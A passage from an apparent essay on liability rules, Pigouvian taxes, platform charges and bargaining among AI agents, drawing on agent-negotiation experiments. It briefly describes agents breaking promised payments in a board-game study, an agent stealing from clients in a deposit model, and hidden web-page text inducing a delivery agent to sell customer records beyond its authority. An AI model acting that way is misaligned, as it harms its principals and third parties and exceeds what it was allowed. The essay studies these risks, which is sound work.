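Suppose firm A's agent has put wrong stock figures in a shared database, and firm B will lose 60 if its agent relies on them. A could have prevented the loss by checking the figures, at a cost of 30. B can still prevent it by comparing them with its own records, at a cost of 10. B is therefore the *least-cost avoider*, the party who can prevent the harm most cheaply. A rule of contributory negligence would deny B compensation if B failed to take due care. If the firms cannot negotiate and the court knows these figures, the rules work as follows.

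| Rule | Who checks the figures, and why | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | B, because it would bear the loss | 10 |
| Strict liability | A, because it would owe 60 and B has no reason to check | 30 |
| Strict liability with contributory negligence | B, because otherwise it has no claim | 10 |
| Negligence, if the court considers only A's costs | A, because checking costs less than the loss | 30 |
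| Negligence, if the court compares both firms' costs | B, because A is not at fault for leaving the check to B | 10 |

Strict liability alone thus wastes 20 here. A veto would waste the same amount, because A would have to prevent the harm itself. Coase saw the same problem with the farmer who had no reason to stop planting. A court can solve it without a negotiation by refusing compensation to a victim who ignored a cheap precaution.

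Shavell warns against treating every accident as though only one side should take care. In another of his examples, the chance of losing 100 is 15% if neither side takes care. The victim can reduce it to 12% by spending 2, and the injurer can reduce it to 10% by spending 3. If both do, it falls to 6% and the expected total cost is 11, the lowest of the four cases. Without liability, only the victim takes care, and the total is 14. Under strict liability alone, only the injurer does, and the total is 13. Both take care under negligence or under strict liability with contributory negligence. Many harms between agents probably have this structure, since A can test its agent before releasing it and B can keep backups.

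Rules that consider the victim's care are harder to apply. To decide whether B should have checked the figures, a court generally has to know what it would have cost A to check them. Shavell concludes that strict liability with contributory negligence is not much simpler than negligence. Its main advantage is that the court need not find out how much care the injurer actually took.

### Developers, users and strangers

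Maarten Herbosch, a legal scholar, applies this theory to AI in *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025). He argues that today's agents are similar enough to ordinary products that existing law can handle them with some adjustments. He doubts that bargaining will solve the problem, partly because nobody can predict an agent's behaviour well enough to negotiate over it. He also adds a third party to the analysis, because the firm that develops an agent is often not the one that uses it.

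If only the user is at risk, Herbosch sees some merit in leaving the loss with the user, who can then decide how far to trust the agent. A well-informed user would also choose better agents, which would reward good developers. But when developers cannot fully predict how a system will behave, they cannot fully describe its risks. For highly complex systems such as self-driving cars, he therefore favours strict liability for the developer, reduced to the extent that the user was careless.

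The case for liability is stronger when the victim is a stranger. Herbosch's examples are a patient whose doctor uses an agent to read scans and a cyclist hit by a partly automated car. Neither may know that AI is involved, so leaving them with the loss would not make them more careful. Responsibility should fall on the developer and the user. In a shorter essay, *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025), he says the developer is usually best placed to reduce the risk because it chooses the training data and safeguards.

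American law does not fully follow this reasoning. Manufacturers are strictly liable for production flaws, but they usually pay for design flaws only if they could reasonably have made the product safer. Courts would probably treat most AI errors as design flaws. Herbosch would treat poor training data as a production flaw, making developers strictly liable for it. He also sees a danger in too much liability, because early versions of a technology can lead to improvements that benefit everyone, and a developer cannot charge for those benefits. He thinks the public should sometimes bear part of the risk.

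Unlike the patient or the cyclist, Firm B chose to connect its agent to a shared service, and it can program the agent to check what it reads. Herbosch's principle that users should answer for risks they understand suggests that B should answer for those it understands. Strict liability with contributory negligence therefore suits many harms between agents better than strict liability alone. A court should still require precautions only against risks B could have known about. If A's own developer could not predict how A's agent would behave, B was even less able to.

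### When courts pay victims too little

Calabresi and Melamed accept that damages can be unfair to owners. An owner who says his land is worth $12,000 to him, when his neighbours sold identical plots for $10,000, may be holding out for more or telling the truth. Hylton considers this the central weakness of liability rules, and like Smith he expects it to discourage investment and encourage protective spending.

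Hylton therefore rejects the newer view that property rules have no advantage when bargaining is easy. But when bargaining is very difficult, he prefers a liability rule if some injurers would gain more than their victims lose. So he agrees with Kaplow and Shavell about most accidents between strangers.

Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar whom Hylton cites, makes the same objection about protective spending to damages set at the average harm. This is less of a problem for accidental harm, because A's agent does not choose to delay the firms with the most to lose, unlike the agent in the earlier example that took only the most valuable port slots. A firm with unusually high losses can also be right to protect itself. If a delay would cost B 200 and the court would award 60, B has a good reason to keep a backup.

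The objection is strongest where courts consistently award too little. Suppose A's possible gains are the same as before, but the harm is always 90 and the court sets damages at 45. A then queries at full speed whenever it gains 50, 70 or 100, and the firms together lose an average of 12.5 a day, whereas under a veto they would lose nothing. Correct damages of 90 would give them an average joint gain of only 2.5 a day, so they would lose much more from low damages than they would gain from accurate ones. A veto is safer where harm usually exceeds the gain and courts tend to underestimate the harm.

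Lawmakers can also add a premium to damages. In the nineteenth century, some American states let people who built watermills flood their neighbours' land if they paid 150% of its market value. Ayres and Balkin suggest that legislators may have been estimating what the land was worth to an average owner. Epstein replies that the laws in practice mostly affected farmland, which has less personal value to its owner than a home does, and that they included other safeguards for owners. In the example, a 50% premium would raise damages from 45 to 67.5. A would then query at full speed only when it gained 70 or 100, and the average joint loss would fall from 12.5 a day to 2.5.

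## The case for taxes, platform charges and bans

Damages work only if somebody claims them. Suppose firm A's full-speed querying delays 600 firms that each lose 0.10 a day, instead of costing firm B 60 a day. The total harm is the same, but nobody will sue over 0.10, and A cannot negotiate with 600 firms. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed that the state charge for a harmful act an amount equal to the harm it does to others. This remedy needs neither lawsuits nor negotiation. Knowledge Problem, an economics blog, gives the example of a papermaker that puts waste into a river. A tax on paper equal to the harm to third parties would reduce the waste to its best level, which is not zero.

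A Pigouvian tax suits agents best when the harms are small and numerous and a machine can count the acts. Suppose that querying at full speed means 6,000 extra requests a day, and each costs the other users a total of 0.01. The operator of the service could add 0.01 to the price of every extra request. A would pay 60 a day to make them all, for a gain of 100. But if 4,000 of them bring in 96 and the other 2,000 bring in only 4, A's agent would drop the 2,000, because they would cost A 20. The joint gain would then rise from 40 a day to 56. A court could achieve this with damages only if it could put a figure on the harm from each request.

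### Who sets the price and who gets the money

Calabresi and Melamed treat an excise tax as a kind of liability rule, since the state sets the price and the people harmed cannot refuse it, but the tax differs from ordinary damages.

| | Damages | Pigouvian tax |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the price | A court | A legislature, a regulator or a platform |
| Who receives the money | The victim | The state or the platform |
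| When it is due | After the harm | At the time of the act, whether or not harm follows |
| What the price reflects | The loss in this case | The expected loss from acts of this kind |

A firm that has already paid a tax or platform charge cannot avoid it by going bankrupt, and nobody has to work out which user the firm's requests delayed. Victims receive no compensation, so they still have a reason to protect themselves, as B could by fetching its data overnight. But victims who cannot protect themselves bear their own losses.

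The rate can also be wrong. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a tax that underestimates the harm leaves part of it unpriced. Knowledge Problem criticises Pigou's approach for assuming that the size of the harm is known. Courts have the same difficulty when they set damages, but a court's mistake affects one case, while a wrong rate misprices every request until somebody changes it.

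### Platforms as tax collectors

The company that operates a shared service can run such a scheme instead of the state. It can count each request and refuse the next one until the account is paid, and pay-per-access schemes already exist. The survey *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes congestion among agents as a market failure that platforms can correct with prices that change with demand.

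In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin, Krier and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply the idea to shared data. An agent that fills a common database with near-copies of existing entries makes searches more expensive and less accurate for everyone else. The database operator could compare each new entry with existing ones and charge more for closer matches, so that an entry 95% redundant would cost a lot and a new, verifiable one very little. Tomašev and colleagues concede that redundancy is sometimes useful, so the measure would have to fit the task. Similarity also doesn't always track harm. A false stock figure may resemble nothing else in the database, so the fee would deter duplicates better than false entries unless the operator can check what agents write.

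Tomašev and colleagues also suggest tiny taxes on messages between agents, modelled on financial transaction taxes, to discourage spam and constant polling. If warning signs appear, the platform could automatically raise these charges or limit how many requests an agent may send. A limit is better than a price when harm jumps at a threshold. If a service runs smoothly up to a million requests an hour and then fails, its operator knows how many requests are too many but would have to guess what price would keep traffic below that number. But a limit may block a valuable request and let through a trivial one.

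Unlike a neutral tax authority, a platform has a stake in the charges it sets. It keeps the revenue, so an operator without close rivals may charge more than the cost of the harm. Operators also care most about customers who might leave, so a platform may lose nothing by letting agents on its service flood somebody else's website.

Platforms can also demand a deposit, which a well-behaved agent gets back. Tomašev and colleagues would require one before high-consequence tasks. If an independent AI overseer found the agent malicious or negligent, the money would go to an insurance pool or to the harmed party. Such a deposit is closer to a fine or damages secured in advance than to a tax, because somebody still has to decide who was at fault. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could put up computing time instead of cash.

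Deposits matter most when an agent can cheat and come back under a new name. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model this choice in *Tempting the Agent*. A better reputation gives the agent more to lose, but it also brings in more business to steal from, so the temptation can grow with the reputation. Suppose an agent earns a fee of 50 and could steal 500 from its clients, and that locking up a deposit costs it 2% of the sum. Leaving reputation aside, the agent earns 50 minus 2% of the deposit if it is honest, and 500 minus the whole deposit if it steals. The deposit has to be at least about 460 for the agent to earn more by being honest. In the model, deposits also make honest work less profitable, which can reduce the effort an agent puts into quality.

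Deposits can be large. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of agents, recommends a deposit of three times the task's value, divided by the product of the chance of catching misconduct and the share of the deposit that the culprit forfeits. For a high-risk task worth $100,000, the agent has to lock up about $376,000, typically for hours or days. Tying up a smaller deposit of $324,000 costs only about $89 a day. But the owner must have or borrow the money, which favours large institutions unless small operators pool their funds.

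### A tax rate learned by software

Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, let a program search for the right rate. (The name stands for "Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax".) In their experiments, several agents learn by trial and error to increase their own rewards. A separate "tax planner" observes the whole situation and every agent's action, then sets each agent's tax rate and its share of the revenue. The planner learns too, and its reward is the sum of all the agents' rewards. An agent's own reward changes by

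−(its tax rate × its reward) + (its share × total tax revenue).

In one game, Escape Room, an agent earns 10 by opening a door, but only if enough others pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. Selfish agents wait for others to do so. If the planner gave 30% of the winner's 10 to a single lever-puller, that agent would end up with 2 instead of −1. With learned taxes, the agents quickly reached the best joint reward (9 with two agents and 8 with three), while ordinary learning agents failed completely.

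In a second game, Cleanup, agents pick apples that grow only if somebody clears waste, and clearing waste earns nothing. The planner's taxes led five agents to divide the work. Two picked apples full time and paid heavy taxes, one cleaned full time and received a large allowance, and two did some of each.

Unlike any real authority, the planner knew every agent's reward and changed it directly, so no agent could hide its rewards or leave. A platform can see A's requests, but not how much they are worth to A or how much the delay harms B. Hua and colleagues leave a decentralised version to future work.

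*From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (2025) shows another difficulty with tolls that adjust continually to current congestion. The authority has to observe how users are spread across their options. Even then, users may settle into a pattern that no small change would improve, although a large joint shift would.

### Rules built into the interface

The way programs interact can enforce a rule, as when software collects a charge. Desai and Riedl (2025) argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that such rules can discipline AI agents better than the law written for human agents. That law relies on penalties, such as lost pay or a lawsuit, that do not deter software. An application programming interface (API), through which one program requests something from another, can reject a request that does not meet its terms.

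In one of Desai and Riedl's examples, an absent-minded historian asks her agent to acquire any references to an obscure theory and sets no maximum price. The agent tries to buy a rare book after two sellers' pricing programs have driven its price up to $24 million. The card company's system declines the payment because it exceeds her credit limit, so no court has to undo the sale. Desai and Riedl add that if a company's agents cause too many returns and disputed payments, sellers can refuse to deal with them.

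The book example works because the card company has its own reason to stop the sale. When A's agent queries a shared service, A wants the answer and the operator may want the fee, but the firm that has to wait takes no part in the exchange. The interface protects that firm only if the operator or the law imposes a charge or a limit. An interface can also check the wrong thing, as when the port's booking system accepted the haulier's agent because the leaked password was genuine.

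### When a tax meets a bargain

In *Externality* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Craig Stubblebine raised a different objection, which applies even to a perfectly accurate tax. In the earlier example of the two firms, A gains 100 a day from full-speed querying and B loses 60. A tax of 60 leaves A with 40. B would pay up to 60 to end the delay, so it offers A 50 to slow down, and A accepts.

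| | A | B | State | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of 60, no deal | +40 | −60 | +60 | 40 |
| Tax of 60, B pays A 50 to slow down | +50 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Damages of 60 | +40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Each firm gains 10 from the deal, but the state loses 60 in tax, and the deal ends an activity worth more than the harm it does. With an accurate tax, such a deal is possible whenever A's gain from the activity is between one and two times the harm. Damages avoid the problem because B, once compensated, has no reason to pay A to stop.

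The deal is worth only 20 to the two firms together. If arranging it costs 50, they won't make it, and the tax works. If software reduces that cost to 1, they will make it, and the tax fails. When two known firms are in conflict, cheaper bargaining therefore strengthens the case for paying the charge to the victim or having no tax at all. A tax is safer in the case of the 600 firms that lose 0.10 each, because none of them would pay A to stop. But if their agents could cheaply pool their offers, the tax would fail there too.

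The state could also charge B 60 for any slowdown that B buys, which is the revenue the state loses. B would then have to spend at least 100 to avoid a loss of 60, so B would not make the deal. To impose this charge, the state would have to find out about private deals between agents.

Other economists reply that bargaining can itself be a reason for a tax. Rosenkranz and Schmitz (2007), in *Can Coasean Bargaining Justify Pigouvian Taxation?*, consider investments that affect the other party and that a court cannot verify. If the parties always bargain after investing, one may capture part of the return on the other's investment, which economists call the hold-up problem.

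Suppose A is free to query, the harm to B is 140, and the firms split any gain from a deal equally. B pays A 120 to slow down. B could spend 30 a day on a new service that would earn 50, but only if A slows down. Once B has built the service, slow querying is worth 190 to B, and A's price for slowing down rises to 145. B would gain 50 but spend 30 on the service and pay A another 25, so it doesn't build it. With a tax of 140 on full-speed querying, A would slow down anyway, and B would keep the whole net return of 20. Giving B a veto would protect this investment equally well, but B could then demand part of the return whenever A invested in making its own querying more valuable.

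MacKenzie and Ohndorf (2016), in *Coasean bargaining in the presence of Pigouvian taxation*, find that bargaining under an existing tax may be better than bargaining without one when securing the right is costly. For example, a right to query that is worth 100 untaxed is worth 40 after a tax of 60, so A would spend less on lawyers and lobbyists to obtain it. Neither reply removes Buchanan and Stubblebine's problem when the rights are already clear and neither firm has an investment to protect.

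### Rights that nobody should sell

A tax allows anyone willing to pay it to go ahead. Calabresi and Melamed explain when the law should forbid a sale instead. In their example, a landowner wants to sell to a polluter, and the state could tax such sales by the amount they cost the neighbours. But if that amount is clearly more than anyone would pay, a ban has the same result and saves the expense of calculating the tax.

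Agents could trade rights of this kind. Suppose a software company holds the secret key it uses to prove to 10,000 customers that its updates are genuine. If it sold the key to another firm's agent, buyer and seller might both profit while the customers were exposed to intruders. The company's right to refuse a sale would not protect the customers, because the company is the one selling.

Some losses are also too large for anyone to compensate. Suppose an act has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a loss of 10 billion. The expected harm is 1 million, but a firm with assets of 50 million can expect to pay only 5,000 in damages. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Taxing the firm 1 million before it acts would correct its incentives, but only if the state knew the odds. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, the tax would be only a tenth of the expected harm.

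*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) would require highly autonomous commercial agents to carry financial guarantees in proportion to the harm they could do. But it warns that private capital may be unable to insure against the system-wide effects of near-AGI systems, which are close to human ability across most tasks. Krier relies on bans for catastrophic risks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* doubts that governments can credibly cap AI capabilities, so banning particular acts, such as breaking into a power grid, looks more practical than banning agents capable of them.

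Bans also benefit some groups. Calabresi and Melamed warn that people who give other reasons for a ban may want to enrich one group. A platform that cites security when it excludes outside agents may mainly be protecting its own agent from competition.

Consent can also come from an agent that had no authority to give it. Suppose B's agent, whose job is to book deliveries, sells A's agent access to B's customer records. Desai and Riedl explain that a human agent has actual authority only for acts that the agent reasonably believes the principal has agreed to. A human assistant told to get an urgent document to another city by 9 a.m. can probably choose a $150 courier over a $75 one, but could not reasonably believe that this allows selling the firm's files. It is unclear what a program "reasonably believes", though, and hidden text on a web page might induce B's agent to agree to the sale.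 The contract may bind B anyway if its agent appeared to have authority.

The law could bar agents from selling certain rights but let their principals sell them. Calabresi and Melamed note that inalienability rules can set conditions for a valid sale instead of forbidding it. People may want such limits on themselves, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. B could likewise list what its agent may sell and require a named employee to approve anything else. A's agent would need access to the list before making a deal. Otherwise B could keep the deals that turned out well and disown the rest. Third parties could then never rely on B's agent, a point Desai and Riedl make about human agents.

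## Whether AI agents make bargaining cheap

Seb Krier's case for tradable rights depends on agents making deals much cheaper to arrange. In the earlier example of firms A and B, arranging a day's permission cost 50, which was more than the deal was worth.

The 50 covers several tasks. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. They also expect agents to make it cheaper to find out what people want, enforce agreements and verify identities. The example still leaves out private information, so B's agent may have to work out what a delay costs B, but it doesn't hide the answer from A's agent. Suppose the 50 divides as follows, and agents reduce some parts much more than others.

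| Cost | What the two firms have to do | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Find out whom to deal with | 5 | 1 |
| Preference elicitation | Work out what speed is worth to A and what delay costs B | 10 | 8 |
| Negotiation | Agree on a price | 12 | 1 |
| Drafting | Put the terms into a contract | 10 | 1 |
| Monitoring | Check that A's agent keeps to the terms | 5 | 2 |
| Enforcement | Collect the money, or stop the querying if A doesn't pay | 8 | 6 |
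| Total | | 50 | 19 |

The permission is worth 40 to the two firms together, so they now make the deal and have 21 left to share. The figures are illustrative, but any real saving would be limited in the same way, because once negotiation is nearly free, the total cost depends on the costs that agents don't reduce.

### Finding a partner and knowing what to ask for

AI agents most obviously reduce the effort of searching. A person might phone three suppliers, while an agent can request and compare many quotes at once. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in a simulated market built at Microsoft. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. Each customer wanted one to three particular dishes and one or two amenities, such as live music, and a purchase was worth nothing unless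 it met all of these requirements. The customers' agents wrote their own search queries, questioned the businesses and paid.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents came very close to the best possible result for customers when they were given the three best-matching businesses. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. With 100 results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. All the models favoured the first proposal they received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

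Developers have since replaced these models with stronger ones, which may search better. Poor search also matters less when B already knows that A's agent is slowing it down. It would matter more if B had to work out which of several hundred agents was worth paying to slow down.

An agent also has to know what its principal would accept. Shahidi and colleagues expect this to be easier when only a few things matter. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, but a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout and many other things. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then traded the employees' belongings without consulting them again, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One participant ended up with a snowboard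 identical to the one he already owned, but participants were broadly satisfied.

B's problem looks more like the house seller's, because delay costs it money and little else. But B's agent has to get its estimate of that cost from inside the firm. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, a comment on Hadfield and Koh's chapter, points out that employees may have reasons to mislead their own firm's agent. His example is a worker who conceals how much a new component would raise productivity. A manager at B who wanted a larger budget might likewise exaggerate the cost of delay, and B's agent, however fast its software, would then turn down offers that B ought to accept.

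### Reaching agreement

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between agents based on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the state of demand and a seller who did not had to agree on a quantity and a payment. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time, and ignoring any loss from delay, their contracts achieved 95.4% of the greatest possible gain. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, while perfectly rational bargainers would have taken 1.25. When each extra round reduced the value of the deal, the delay used up 21–34% of the possible gain.

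How much this matters depends on how long a round takes. Three rounds between two programs may take seconds, and Liang and Xu themselves treat the cost of delay as a stress test. The cost becomes significant if a person at each firm has to approve every offer. Suppose each round then takes a day and the harm to B is 60. B's veto keeps A's agent slow during the talks, so each extra round costs the firms 40.

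Agents may also have less reason to hurry than people do. Shahidi and colleagues note that an agent's time costs little, so the agent can start early, run many negotiations at once and keep going. It could begin haggling in January 2026 over a holiday rental for the summer of 2027. A long negotiation is harmless for a rental, but a firm that is losing money every day loses more the longer its agent bargains.

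Agents that follow fixed rules can miss a deal that both principals want. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, imagine an author's agent that offers a discount only after three refusals and a buyer's agent that walks away after two. Suppose B's agent asks 110 for a day's permission and would drop to 80 after a third refusal. A's agent refuses twice and leaves, although each firm would have gained 20 at a price of 80. Both programs worked as designed. Two people would probably see the problem and try again, but software can repeat the mistake in thousands of negotiations before anyone notices.

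In another of their examples, a dozen agents request a licence for the same work at once. The author's agent takes this as a sign of high demand and raises its price. All twelve decline, although several would have paid a moderate price. Negotiations over a co-written work can also deadlock if one author's agent grants permission and the other's refuses.

These cases are hypothetical, and agents built on current AI models are probably seldom so rigid, given the 98.9% agreement rate. The greater danger may be that principals choose tough agents on purpose. Hadfield and Koh point out that someone who bargains through a representative often does better with one who is less eager for a deal. Human representatives have preferences of their own, but a firm could in theory give an AI agent almost any preferences it liked. If both sides choose tough agents, they may reach no deal and lose the gain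 they are competing for. Suppose B tells its agent never to accept less than 85, and A tells its agent never to pay more than 75. Either instruction might work against a softer opponent, but together they prevent a deal and cost the firms 40 a day.

### Agreements that hold

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents keep their promises, with a board game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each square. One starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones. A player who reaches the far corner earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and one who doesn't earns nothing. Each player can promise to cover some of the other's moves with its own chips, but nothing enforces the promise. Six models each played against a copy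 of themselves on 80 boards.

Without contracts, the players failed to make 32% of the payments they had promised. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models. Some players missed payments because they had run out of chips, not out of bad faith.

The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, an AI judge turned the agreement into a short piece of code listing who would pay for which square. The game transferred the chips automatically, and a player who couldn't pay scored zero. In another version, the conversation served as the contract, and the judge reread it at every turn to decide whether it covered the proposed move.

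Coded contracts raised the players' joint score from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum. On the boards where each player needed the other's chips, both players finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a coded contract, and 46% with a natural-language contract. Both kinds of contract covered roughly 2.6 squares per game. The players needed four between them, so they had to arrange the rest during play. Players with natural-language contracts proposed about half as many further deals, and when they declined one, they usually cited the contract they already had.

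These were small or older models, most of them played each board only once, and none played against a different model. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what the best agents can do now. Broken promises are likely to remain a problem for longer, because even a more capable agent can lose by relying on a promise that the other side has a reason to break.

Code can bind A and B only where a machine can observe what they do. For example, the operator of the shared service can count A's queries and release B's payment only while the count stays below a limit. A promise not to write misleading figures into a shared database is harder to code, because somebody has to judge whether a figure is misleading. Wyse and colleagues also expect coded contracts to work less well when the parties cannot foresee everything that might happen.

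Agents could write longer contracts to cover more possibilities. Bryan asks who would sign a 20,000-page contract, and whether a person should be liable for terms that nobody could read and understand. If a lawyer had to check each day's permission at a cost of 25, the total in the earlier table would rise from 19 to 44, and a deal worth 40 would fall through. A and B could reduce this cost by having people approve a standing contract once and letting the agents settle each day's price within it.

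B also has to know that it is dealing with A. Hadfield and Koh note that American firms must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts, and that no comparable system exists for AI agents. Without one, A could take B's money to slow down one agent and send the same queries through another account. Platforms can require a login, but Shahidi and colleagues observe that a banned user can often open a new account. They discuss digital identity papers and iris scans as ways to stop this. Such systems would cost money and would work well only if most people joined.

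Bryan doubts that better technology will quickly remove these obstacles. A farmer in 1885 could have foreseen electric light in the kitchen and a faster trip to market, but tractors and electric pumps mattered more for farming, and they took decades to spread because they needed new equipment, repair skills, power grids and larger farms. By the same reasoning, agents that negotiate well may not remove the obstacles until firms change their approval procedures and lawmakers decide whom an agent can bind. AI models have improved a great deal since Bryan wrote in October 2025, but his argument concerns institutions and doesn't depend on the models being weak. Still, firms whose agents already use the same service probably have less to change than farms did.

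### Costs that agents add

Cheap negotiation also creates some problems. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. When an AI can write a tailored cover letter for almost nothing, employers receive far more applications, spend more on screening them and find it harder to pick the right person. Offers between agents could cause the same congestion. If offers are free to make, B's agent may receive thousands of worthless ones and have to use computing time on each, which is an externality of the bargaining itself.

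Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging for posts and listings or limiting their number. This would restore some of the cost that agents had removed. A fee of 1 per offer would hardly affect a deal worth 40, but it would rule out an offer from any of the 600 firms in the earlier example that each lose 0.10 a day.

Sellers may also make their prices harder to understand. Price differences between sellers have largely persisted, although many economists once expected the internet to end them by making comparison easy. Shahidi and colleagues think that firms facing capable shopping agents may develop more elaborate ways to obscure their prices. B's agent might advertise permission at 65 and then add fees for peak hours, repeated requests and large files. A's agent would have to work out the total price before it could tell whether full-speed querying was worthwhile. Shahidi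 and colleagues conclude that only evidence can settle whether agents' savings outweigh the new costs.

### When one firm has the better agent

Even if AI agents make bargaining easier, the side with the weaker agent may get a worse deal. In two of the four parallel runs of Anthropic's office market, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable. For the same item, Opus sellers received $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did.

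The people involved did not seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of deals by Haiku at 4.06 on average and deals by Opus at 4.05, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results from the Haiku run. A firm that loses a little in every negotiation may therefore not realise that it needs a better agent.

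Buying the most capable model does not always secure the larger share of the gain from a bargain. Liang and Xu found that a stronger model usually took a larger share than a weaker one from the same company, but not always when the models came from different companies. Alibaba's most capable model kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to another company's model, while Google's kept 48% as a seller.

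Instructions may matter too, though the evidence is mixed. In Anthropic's market, agents told to bargain hard did not get significantly better prices once the researchers accounted for their higher asking prices. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the patience set by each agent's instructions explained 90% of the variation in shares that the design produced. Each side knew how patient the other was, so patience worked as an announced bargaining position, whereas Anthropic's participants mainly changed their agents' manner.

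Giving both sides full information may not close the gap either. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, GPT-5 won about five times as much of the available gain as the much smaller GPT-4o-mini, even though both had almost perfect knowledge of the other side. A law that made A and B disclose their figures would therefore still leave the firm with the better agent at an advantage.

Under a veto, this advantage affects the price. If the harm to B is again 60, the price can be anywhere between 60 and 100. B would charge about 79 if its agent kept 48% of the gain, as Google's model did when selling, and about 71 if its agent kept 27%. B would lose roughly 3,000 a year by choosing the weaker negotiator, but A's agent would query at full speed either way.

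Under accurate damages, A pays 60 whichever agents the firms use. No further deal could make both better off, so bargaining skill earns nothing. B breaks even under damages, so they don't protect it better than a veto, which would earn it 11 a day even if it had the weaker agent. Damages more clearly protect A when it has the weaker agent, because under a veto it would have to bargain with a skilled seller. Skill can also affect damages, since one firm may have better lawyers, and if the court sets damages wrongly, the firms have something to negotiate about.

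An agent that accepts a loss causes a more serious problem than one that only gets a bad price, because the deal can also lead to the wrong conduct. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest group of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest. *The Automated but Risky Game*, a 2025 paper by Zhu and colleagues that Liang and Xu cite, also warned of odd behaviour and financial losses when agents negotiate for consumers.

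Suppose the delay costs B 140 and B's agent sells permission for 90. A gains 10, B loses 50, and the firms together are 40 worse off than if A's agent had slowed down. A veto is attractive mainly because consent is supposed to show that a deal benefits both sides, but here B's agent consented to a deal that hurt B. B could prevent such mistakes with a simple program that blocks any sale for less than B's loss, provided the program has the right figure for that loss. The strongest models hardly ever made this error, so it is a weaker objection to bargaining than it was a few years ago.

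### Trading goods and bargaining over harm

Most of these experiments involve a buyer and a seller of ordinary goods. If the talks over a snowboard fail, the owner keeps it and both sides can look for someone else to trade with. B can bargain only with A, because A's agent is causing the delay. If A has the right to continue and the talks fail, the harm goes on. If B pays A to hold its agent back, B has to keep checking that A does so every day. B also has no market price to help it judge what an hour's delay is worth.

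Half of the boards in Wyse and colleagues' game capture part of this difference. On these boards, one player could finish alone but the other needed help, much as A can carry on without B's cooperation. Without contracts, no model found a result that left both players better off than if they had not dealt with each other. Coded contracts raised the dependent player's reward by 68% but did not significantly change the independent player's. The agents often agreed to pay for equal numbers of each other's moves, although the independent player could have asked for more. A firm in A's position would have no reason to sign a contract on those terms.

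*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to a bargain over harm. It uses four standard games in which players who each pursue their own gain all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played in every possible combination. When they could not make agreements, they achieved only 7% of the gain that full cooperation would have brought over everyone defecting.

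The researchers then let each agent propose payments tied to what the players did. The agents voted on the proposals, each player decided whether to accept the winning one, and the game collected the payments automatically. These contracts raised the figure from 7% to 80%. It reached 59% when players instead played repeatedly with the same partner, and only 23–32% when they saw the past conduct of new partners. The gains from contracts were uneven across models. On a scale where 1 is what a player gets when everyone cooperates, one version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and the much older GPT-4o averaged 0.45.

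A contract could solve the prisoner's dilemma by requiring anyone who defects to pay the other player 2. A defector would then gain 1 but pay 2, so neither player would defect. In effect, the players would have agreed on a liability rule with damages equal to the harm, without needing a court to set the amount. A and B could do the same by agreeing on a charge for each delayed request. Easier bargaining can therefore make liability rules work better, as well as help firms trade permissions under a veto.

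Simpler programs can also benefit from contracts. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Haupt and colleagues in which programs that learn by trial and error cooperated better when they could make formal contracts with one another. Tewolde and colleagues add that some contracts of this type rule out wasteful outcomes but can divide the benefits very unequally. Wyse and colleagues point out that the programs in this line of work bargained only over a number in a fixed contract that others had drafted.

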